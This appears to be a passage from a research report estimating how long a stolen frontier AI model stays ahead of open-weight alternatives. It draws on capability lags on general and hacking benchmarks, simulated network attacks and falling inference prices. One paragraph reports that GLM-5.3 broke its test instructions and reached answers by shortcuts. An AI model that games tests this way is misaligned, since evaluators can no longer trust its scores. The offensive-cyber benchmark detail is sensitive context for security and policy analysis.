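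Poor hosting can't explain the government's result, though, because CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It still found GLM-5.2 well behind Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although the model's developer, Z.ai, had described its coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

The two groups of tests differ in more than secrecy, since V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose questions are public. Open-weight models seem to fall furthest behind on long tasks with many steps. CAISI (2025) found this with Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025. It scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, compared with 89.8% for GPT-5, but only 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

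Private tests are probably more relevant for estimating what a thief gains, since a thief's own tasks are unlikely to resemble a public benchmark. The gap may be even larger in real work than on private tests, because developers also train their models on the general kinds of task that private benchmarks contain, and closed companies can learn from the experience of more customers.

### Lags on the Artificial Analysis index

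The shortest estimates come from the Artificial Analysis index. yaroslavvb took the 23 open-weight models, out of 324 in the index, that had set a new open-weight record, and measured how much earlier a closed model had first reached the same score. The lag ranges from 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, to 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

V4 Pro was thus two months behind on this index and eight months behind in the government's tests. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) suggests why the index might favor open-weight models. The index combines about ten well-known tests, and Lambert thinks Chinese developers can keep up on any test for which someone can build a matching training exercise. He also presumes that they pay slightly more attention to benchmarks than American companies do, because they want to appear close behind. The models do unexpectedly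 well on many obscure tests, so he doesn't consider them weak, but they fall far behind on a few unusual ones, including ARC-AGI-2 and WeirdML, a set of novel programming problems.

The choice of index also affects the apparent trend. yaroslavvb finds that the lag has shrunk since late 2024, to between 2 and 3.5 months. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* calculates the lag from ECI scores instead and gets a noticeably different curve, without the sharp drop at the end of an earlier chart based on Artificial Analysis scores. On the 17 separate benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since.

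Extrapolating the trend is risky when estimates of past lags disagree so much. In June, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) fitted a straight line to open-weight models' lags on the Artificial Analysis index and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. That date has passed, and the best open-weight models are still some months behind.

There are few newer general estimates. Epoch AI's lag studies from September and October 2026 cover particular skills, including hacking, where Barry found a lag of six to seven months. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, gives a lag of four months for Chinese models. That matches the ECI estimate from May, so it may not be independent evidence.

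### Other reasons why the figures differ

The figures also depend on the day of measurement. The lag is shortest on the day a strong open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one arrives. yaroslavvb measures only on release days and so records the shortest lags, while Epoch AI's daily average includes the days between releases. If a new open-weight record-holder arrives every three months, including those days adds about a month and a half to the average.

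The comparisons also cover different groups of models. CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, while Epoch AI compares closed models with open-weight ones. This difference has mattered little since mid-2024, because most leading open-weight models have been Chinese. A group's hardware matters more, because a group with only a gaming computer has a worse substitute for the stolen model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year, a longer lag than any of the general averages above.

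Developers sometimes announce a model before they publish the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service in mid-July 2026, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the weights would follow on 27 July. For a group that can't use hosted services, the lag lasts until the weights are published.

Closed companies hold back some of their best models. Epoch AI, which includes only models with enough public test results, gives this as the other reason its estimate may be too low. Even released models may have existed for months beforehand. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also calculate that if Claude Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, about 114 days passed before the release of Claude Fable 5. A theft at the end of training would lengthen the window by the time between training and release.

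### Looking back and looking forward

Most of these estimates measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open-weight model. A thief instead needs to know how long it will take for an open-weight model to match a closed model stolen today.

The two measures can give different answers even with the same scores. In the simplified example above, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind in April 2026, because closed models had passed its level in November. But someone who stole GPT-5 when it came out on 7 August 2025 would have stayed ahead of open-weight models for about eight and a half months, since Kimi K2.6 appears to have been the first of them to beat GPT-5, judging by Epoch AI's scores. The backward measure gives a shorter gap because it starts only when a clearly better closed model than GPT-5 appeared, three months after GPT-5's release.

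The estimates of four and eight months differ partly because CAISI and Epoch AI count from different dates. CAISI said that V4 Pro matched GPT-5 and counted from GPT-5's release. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the best closed model was no better than the open-weight one. On scores alone, an open-weight model caught up with GPT-5 in late April 2026 in both sets of tests.

However, the exact date is sensitive to how a match is defined. GLM-5.1, released two weeks before Kimi K2.6, scored 149.94, just below GPT-5's 150.00. Under the 5% rule, an open-weight model would have matched GPT-5 earlier.

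Cloutier and colleagues measured some forward lags directly. They divided the history of language models into three periods, chose a set of benchmarks for each, and timed how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that led at the start of that period. The table combines some of their results with others from the studies above.

| Closed model | Released | Open-weight match | Months | Source |
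|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2 | 14 | Epoch AI |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | Epoch AI |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 8.5 | Cloutier and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 | Cloutier and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | GLM-5.2 | 6 | Cloutier and colleagues; CAISI |
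| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |

The median lag is six months, but there are only seven cases and they rely on different tests. The GPT-5.2 result is the best supported, since two organisations reached it with different benchmarks. The last row partly conflicts with that result, because if GLM-5.2 had only just caught up with GPT-5.2, it is unlikely to have also matched GPT-5.4.

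Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up has halved from each period to the next. This conclusion rests on only three periods and depends on which closed model marks the start of each. In the latest period, the catch-up time is 4.8 months counting from Opus 4.5 but 6 months counting from GPT-5.2.

Forward lags are harder to measure because the most important ones, those of the newest closed models, haven't ended yet. Leaving out unmatched models biases the average lag downward. Of the closed models released in the past six months, only those that open-weight models have already matched have a known lag, so the average known lag must be under six months, however long the other lags turn out to be. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They record those patients as having survived for at least the number of months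 observed, and analysts could treat unmatched models the same way.

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If open-weight models also improve at that rate, they will need roughly seven months to make up the average gap of 8 points, or six to nine months across the gap's confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. This forecast is longer than the backward lag of four months partly because it requires open-weight models to close the whole gap, without the 5% rule's allowance.

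A forward lag also depends on what the thief wants to do. R1 caught up with o1-preview on some individual benchmarks in 4.3 months, but the updated R1 took 8.5 months to catch up on the combined score that Cloutier and colleagues used. A thief who needed o1-preview only for the tasks on which R1 did well would have lost the advantage in about half the time.

The case of Claude Fable 5 is even less clear. It came out in June 2026, and by August Kimi K3 had overtaken it on Cloutier and colleagues' combined score. By that measure, a stolen copy would have stayed ahead of open-weight models for about two months at most. But Fable 5 was still three points ahead in the reported scores on the Artificial Analysis index, and Cloutier and colleagues kept using it for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the software that Anthropic supplies with the model, which a thief might not have, and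 largely to benchmarks being an imperfect guide to real work.

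## How far open-weight models trail in hacking and other particular skills

A thief usually wants a model for a particular purpose, so its value depends on how long it stays better than the open-weight substitute at that purpose. General indexes can be a poor guide to this. Kimi K3 scored within three points of Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, but British and American government testers found it far behind the best American models at hacking. A gang with a stolen copy of one of those models would have had a large advantage over a gang using Kimi K3 in breaking into companies' networks, but a much smaller one in ordinary programming.

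### Short tasks and a simulated network

Most of the evidence on individual skills concerns hacking. The most detailed study, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models. It uses 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

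GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, both overall and at each of the four difficulty levels. The top level, expert, had only eight tasks, so the result there is weak evidence. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also let the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, covers about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when new. V4 Pro's lag on the network was therefore more than seven months, outside the study's headline range of four to seven.

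AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The difference affects the value of a theft, since a group might fix the second problem with better supporting software instead of a stolen model.

In AISI's earlier internal tests, open-weight models from January to September 2025 trailed by six to ten months, so the gap has narrowed. But AISI warns that the new result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched only closed models that came out before that jump.

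Lyptus Research found a similar lag, 5.7 months, on a separate set of 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. Lyptus rates a model by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. The horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and reached about three hours with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Because the lag equals one doubling time, open-weight models could manage tasks about half as long.

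A bigger token budget may make up for that lag. GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus allowed it ten million tokens instead of two million. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that gain equals ten months of progress, more than the whole lag. If open-weight models gained as much from extra tokens, a group could match a stolen model by spending five times as much on running a free one. GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 suggests open-weight models sometimes gain less.

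### What the open-weight models cost to run

The open-weight models were also cheaper than the closed models they matched. The table gives AISI's estimates, based on the developers' advertised prices. The costs per task cover only tasks that both models in the pair solved every time.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One short task: Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| One short task: Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |
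| One run on the network: Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 | $46 |
| One run on the network: Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | $85 | $1.19 |

These prices are a rough guide to a thief's costs. Someone with a stolen copy of Opus 4.5 would pay for chips and electricity, not Anthropic's list price, which presumably includes a profit. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, so its real costs may have differed.

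Still, for tasks that both Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro can do reliably, a stolen Opus 4.5 would probably have been no better than the free V4 Pro, and more expensive to run. For the price of one task with Opus 4.5, a group could make about 45 attempts with V4 Pro. Repeated attempts help only if the model can sometimes do the task.

### Kimi K3 and the hardest step

Kimi K3 shows how much an average can hide. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model's launch in July 2026, reported results on ExploitBench, a test based on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model has to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and it gets partial credit for intermediate stages. The highest stage lets an attacker run any code on the target.

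Kimi K3 scored 32% overall on cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The gap was wider at the highest stage, which Kimi K3 reached on none of the 41 tasks and the leading models reached on 20 on average. Bad luck can't explain the difference, since a model with even a 7% chance on each task would succeed at least once in 41 attempts about 95% of the time.

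On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but well behind the best American models at 28.5. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so the difference between 17 and 28.5 is larger than it looks. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

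Long tasks magnify small differences in ability. Suppose for simplicity that all 32 steps were equally hard and that one failure ended the attack. A model that succeeded at 93% of steps would finish about one run in ten, while a model that succeeded at 98.7% would finish about two in three. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

A thief who needs complete exploits gains little from an open-weight model that makes only partial progress toward them. For that thief, a stolen copy of a leading model would have kept nearly all of its value in July 2026, even though open-weight models had improved from 24% to 32% on ExploitBench since June. This fits the constant shape of decline.

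The two institutes tested the American models with the developers' system-level safeguards switched off. This makes the scores suitable for valuing a stolen model, because the filters a company runs around its service are not part of the weights. Ordinary customers get less help with hacking from these models than the scores suggest.

Distillation may be one reason for Kimi K3's uneven abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable 5's outputs. If those outputs mostly covered general knowledge and programming, Kimi K3 would have learned less about hacking. But distillation from Fable 5 can't fully explain the imbalance, because Kimi K2 Thinking had the same one in November 2025, seven months before Fable 5 came out.

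### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Hacking is itself too broad a category. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) separates finding software flaws from building exploits for them. It concludes that Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploitation, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

Open-weight models are closer to the frontier in finding flaws. Z.ai's page for its August 2026 model, *GLM-5.3*, gives results for both skills.

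| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws), % | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 78.1 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits), % | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 40.0 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym (building exploits), tasks solved out of 869 in six hours | 39 | 70 | 130 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 matched Fable 5 on CyberGym two months after Fable 5's release, but all six models score between 77% and 85%, so the test no longer separates strong models from weaker ones. The two exploitation tests do, and on ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved about half as many tasks as the leading closed models.

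The table also shows how quickly an open-weight developer can catch up in one skill. GLM-5.3 came two months after GLM-5.2 and scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench, although Z.ai built both on the same base model and changed only the later stages of training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai says the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company had expected. A thief who expected open-weight models to improve at their usual rate would have lost much of the stolen model's advantage in hacking sooner than planned.

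### Whether open-weight models have matched Claude Mythos Preview

One open-weight model probably matched Mythos Preview at hacking in August 2026, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. At least one other open-weight model had almost certainly matched it by December.

The earlier candidate is GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. It then released them under a licence that lets anyone use them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe GLM-5.3 as the arrival of the models Anthropic had been expecting since April. They found that it is good at building complete exploits without human help, the task Kimi K3 had failed a month earlier. They work for Anthropic,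 which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making a free rival look dangerous. But Lambert (2026), who thinks people have exaggerated the danger of open weights, agrees in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos.

GLM-5.3 scores slightly lower than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57.2%, and Z.ai reports 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's scores for Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 are two to three points higher than CAISI's, so GLM-5.3 might have scored about 52% in CAISI's version of the test. Mythos Preview also improved after April. In May, a newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, as well as a second network that no model had finished before, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). A thief who had copied the April version would have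 had a weaker model that was easier to match.

Epoch AI's index of hacking ability gives a less certain answer, because it depends on the date from which the lag is counted. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If those months are counted back from GLM-5.3's release, the comparison is with January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3 would not have caught up with that model. If they are counted back from the study's date in mid-October, the comparison is with March or April, and the two models would be about equal.

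The later candidate is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November. AISI found in December that it performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June 2026 model, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. No other open-weight model had reached that level. Open-weight models therefore took about five months to match Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was at the closed frontier in June, so it was presumably at least as good as Mythos Preview. If so, open-weight models took no more than eight months to match Mythos Preview.

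Both results are quicker than the earlier trend implied. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in exploitation, and open-weight models were four to seven months behind the trend, they should have taken 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview. A thief who stole Mythos Preview in April and relied on that forecast would have expected its advantage to last at least twice as long as it probably lasted against GLM-5.3.

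Moonshot says it deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The model still did as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so either the reduction was small or the model would have done even better without it. If other developers reduce their open-weight models' hacking ability more effectively, the lag in that skill could grow while the general lag stays the same. A stolen model would then be more valuable to attackers, at least until someone trained the missing ability back into an open-weight model.

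### Whether hacking lags more than other skills

Epoch AI's studies put open-weight models six to seven months behind in hacking and four months behind in general, which suggests that hacking is one of their weaker skills. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 found the opposite pattern, with the model level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of four months, and with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag. Without the 5% rule, that estimate rises to six months, which is nearly the same as the lag in hacking. So there is no strong reason to assume that a model stolen for hacking stays ahead much longer than one stolen for general use.

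The gaps in scores differ far more than the lags do. The table compares GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview on CAISI's tests.

| Skill | Benchmark | GLM-5.2, % | Mythos Preview, % | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits | ExploitBench | 21.4 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| Hacking puzzles | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 65.6 | 26.3 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | PortBench | 41.7 | 80.1 | 38.4 |
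| Fixing faults in public code | SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 | 89.6 | 14.3 |
| Science problems | FrontierScience | 74.5 | 83.0 | 8.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions | GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 | 92.9 | 1.5 |
| Competition mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 98.6 | 99.5 | 0.9 |

GLM-5.2 could be only four months behind in hacking and still score less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench because closed models had improved so much in those months. When a skill is advancing quickly, a thief gains a lot from stealing a model that is only a few months ahead. On the mathematics and graduate-level science tests, both models score above 90%, so a stolen copy of Mythos Preview would have had almost no advantage over GLM-5.2 on questions of that difficulty.

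### Furniture, software and biology

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed frontier models by about seven months in a very different skill, reasoning about furniture assembly. It tested how well models understand images and space by showing them 60 photographs of three pieces of IKEA furniture being built. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If progress was steady, a seven-month lag meant a gap of about 36 points, roughly as large as the one in building exploits. A stolen frontier model might therefore have been much better than an open-weight one at guiding a robot or checking an assembly line, though photographs of furniture are a narrow basis for that conclusion.

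The lag is longer on long software tasks, but the evidence is old. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the length of task that a model completes half of the time. According to a comment on the forum post *How far behind are open models?*, METR's result for Moonshot's Kimi K2 model of November 2025 was 58 minutes, about the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from that February. That puts the open-weight model more than eight months behind. At an 80% success rate, Kimi K2's limit was 15 minutes, so a user who needed reliable results could have given it only much shorter tasks.

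The gap in software seems to have narrowed since then. *GLM-5.3* reports that Kimi K3 scored 67.5% and GLM-5.3 scored 66.9% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 up to six hours per task. Fable 5 scored 69.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 58.0%. However, developers can see DeepSWE's questions, and open-weight models have tended to do worse on private tests such as PortBench.

The lag is much longer for some skills. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* looked at unusual machine-learning problems in 2025 and found that open-weight models had not caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning models after 11 months. By then, DeepSeek R1 had overtaken o1-preview on the combined score that Cloutier and colleagues used. A thief who wants a stolen model for an unusual task may therefore keep an advantage long after open-weight models match it on general benchmarks.

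There is no comparable estimate here for biology, a potentially dangerous skill. When CAISI asked sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures willingness to help, not ability. The FrontierScience scores, which cover biology along with physics and chemistry, suggest a modest gap in knowledge and reasoning, but they are weak evidence about practical laboratory work.

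The table lists the lags for particular skills. Where the study names a closed model of equal ability, the lag is the time between the two models' release dates.

| Skill | Open-weight model | Closed model matched | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 | AISI |
| Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 | AISI |
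| Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 | AISI |
| Attack on a simulated network | DeepSeek V4 Pro | None; below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 | AISI |
| Attacks on better-protected networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | About 5, to the release of the weights | AISI |
| Hacking, several benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 | CAISI |
| Hacking, Epoch AI's index | GLM-5.3 | Not named | 6–7 | Barry |
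| Hacking, by length of task | Not named | Not named | 5.7 | The Decoder |
| Furniture assembly | Not named | Not named | About 7 | Epoch AI |
| Long software tasks, 2025 | Kimi K2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Over 8 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Unusual machine-learning problems, 2025 | None | o1 | Over 11 | *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* |

### What simulated targets cannot show

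The Last Ones is easier than a real network in several ways. UK AISI and CAISI note that it has no defenders or defensive software, that the attacker faces no penalty for setting off alarms, and that its designers built in a route to the end. The attacker also starts with access to the network. The result for Kimi K3 therefore shows only that it can sometimes take over a small, badly defended network once it has access.

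This could make the measured lag too short. On the simulated network, a group with a weaker model can keep trying. If Kimi K3 really has a one in ten chance of success, seven attempts give it a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, an early failure might alert the victim and end the attack. Reliability would then matter more, and a stolen model that succeeds six or seven times in ten would keep its advantage longer than the number of completed steps suggests. AISI's new networks have stronger security and so come closer to testing this, but neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest of them.

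Other features of the tests could make the lag look longer than it is. AISI did not tune its setup for each open-weight model, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. A determined group would have months to adapt its software to a single model.

Models can also reach correct answers by breaking the rules of a test. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the testing company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed in multi-stage attacks but break its instructions in other tests. If a model finds an answer by a shortcut that exists only in the test, its score overstates how useful it would be against a real target. Closed models may do the same, so these shortcuts could make the lag look either shorter or longer than it is.

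Tests on real software avoid some of these problems. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that Firefox's developer had published but not yet delivered to users. The experiment shows that a free model is already good enough for some serious attacks, so a thief would gain little by stealing a better one for those. But Lambert points out that a working exploit is only one stage of a crime, and that an attacker would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website.

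Evidence from actual attacks is harder to interpret. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert saw little public sign that much had changed, and argued that the world would have coped if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He became less confident after a wave of critical flaws was disclosed in October. Defenders using AI may have found some of those flaws, so the rise in disclosures does not by itself show that attackers had caught up.

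## How fast the price of a given level of capability falls

A firm that can already buy access to a frontier model would steal one mainly to avoid the fee. That saving shrinks as other models give equally good answers for less money. In most studies, the lowest price of reaching a given test score has fallen by a factor of about five to thirteen each year, and faster for scores that only the best models had recently reached. The thief's own costs fall much more slowly, so the saving probably lasts less than a year.

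### Measuring the decline

Researchers usually pick a benchmark score, find the cheapest model that reached it at each date, and fit an exponential curve to the prices. Epoch AI did this in 2025 for six benchmarks. One of its series begins with GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The prices are averages that assume three input tokens for every output token.

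| Date | Cheapest model with at least GPT-4's score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted curve drops from $53 to $0.08 over these 21 months, or about 40-fold a year. Using only the first and last actual prices, the drop is 27-fold a year. Actual prices fell in steps, the largest when Claude 3 Haiku arrived a week after Mistral Large and cut the price to a twelfth.

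If a price falls by a factor of F each year, it is 1/F^t of its starting value after t years. It has halved when F^t = 2, so

half-life in months = 12 · ln 2 / ln F

If the price falls fivefold a year, it halves every 5.2 months. A tenfold annual fall gives a half-life of 3.6 months, and a 40-fold fall gives 2.3 months. Because the half-life depends on the logarithm of the annual factor, very different factors can give fairly similar half-lives. Epoch AI's estimates range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, but the corresponding half-lives range only from 3.8 months to 1.2 months.

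### Why the estimates differ

The 900-fold figure matches Epoch AI's series for the price of reaching GPT-4o's score on GPQA-Diamond, which covers just four models and seven months. The price fell about 60-fold in that time, from $7.50 to $0.12. It would have fallen 900-fold in a year only if it had kept falling as fast for another five months. The ninefold figure matches the series for GPT-3.5 Turbo's level on a coding test, which covers 18 months. Epoch AI warns that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

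Epoch AI compared prices per token, which can mislead when models use different numbers of tokens. Reasoning models, for example, write long chains of working before they answer. If a new model charges half as much per token but writes four times as many, each answer costs twice as much. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies each model's prices by the tokens it used and compares the cost of running a whole test. It includes only models that were cheaper or better than everything before them.

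| Test | Annual fall in cost | 90% confidence interval | Half-life in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 5.0 |
| OTIS-AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 3.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in code) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 5.4 |

The coding estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that costs rose. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the overall fall as five- to tenfold a year. They say this is lower than most of Epoch AI's figures because they count tokens, because their price data begin in April 2024 and so miss the first year or so after GPT-4, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and because they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

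The study grouped models by GPQA-Diamond score and found that the cost of reaching the highest group fell 31-fold a year, halving every 2.4 months. The cost of reaching the lowest group fell only 1.7-fold a year, halving every 15.7 months. A stolen frontier model belongs to the highest group, so the money a thief saves by stealing it should shrink faster than the average suggests.

Roodman and Bye (2026) later found the same pattern over time in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They measured the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 66% a quarter (75-fold a year), and two years later it was falling by 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year). Roodman and Bye suggest that developers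 can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

The most striking example is the price of scoring 75% on GPQA-Diamond. An o3 model from January 2025 could reach that score for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for about 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall.

Two other results suggest a faster decline than five- to tenfold. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post from the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro, uses Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task. It reports that by August 2026, a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. On WeirdML, the set of novel programming problems, the cost of a given score halved roughly every two months between 2023 and 2025. Developers are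 less likely to have tuned their models to such unusual tasks, so benchmark tuning probably does not explain the whole decline.

### Average prices fall more slowly than the cheapest ones

Economists who study the whole market get much smaller numbers. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined about 21,000 posted prices with an estimate of each model's capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token for a given capability fell by about 40% a year (95% confidence interval 10% to 59%), a half-life of 16 months. Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the data. The price for a given capability did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

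Zhang and colleagues applied a similar method to the OpenRouter marketplace between February 2024 and October 2026 and found that the price of a given level of capability fell 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold. Their data include 2024, when competition was driving prices down quickly, and they gave more weight to models that customers use heavily.

Both studies track the typical relationship between price and capability, while Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues track the cheapest model at each level. A stolen copy saves a thief money only if it costs less to use than the cheapest adequate alternative, so the faster rates are more relevant. The slower ones would suit a firm that can't easily switch suppliers, for example because it has approved only a few.

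| Source | What falls | Annual factor | Half-life in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest price per token at a fixed score | 9 to 900 | 3.8 to 1.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole test at a fixed score | 5 to 10 | 5.2 to 3.6 |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest cost per question at a fixed score | 13 | 3.2 |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a fixed level | 30 | 2.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Price per token, adjusted for capability | 3.4 | 6.7 |
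| Zhu | Posted price per token, adjusted for capability | 1.7 | 16.3 |

Zhu also gives a reason to doubt the fastest estimated price declines. Six of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that their questions had leaked into training data. Excluding those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it made the estimated decline much smaller under two of Zhu's three methods. If cheap new models do better on public tests than in real work, estimates based on those tests overstate how fast the price of useful capability is falling.

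Zhu could not establish that the cost of a completed task had fallen either. This is weak evidence against Roodman and Bye's result, because Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from summer 2026, and it covered 14 of the 87 low-cost models in Epoch AI's data.

### Why flagship prices barely fall

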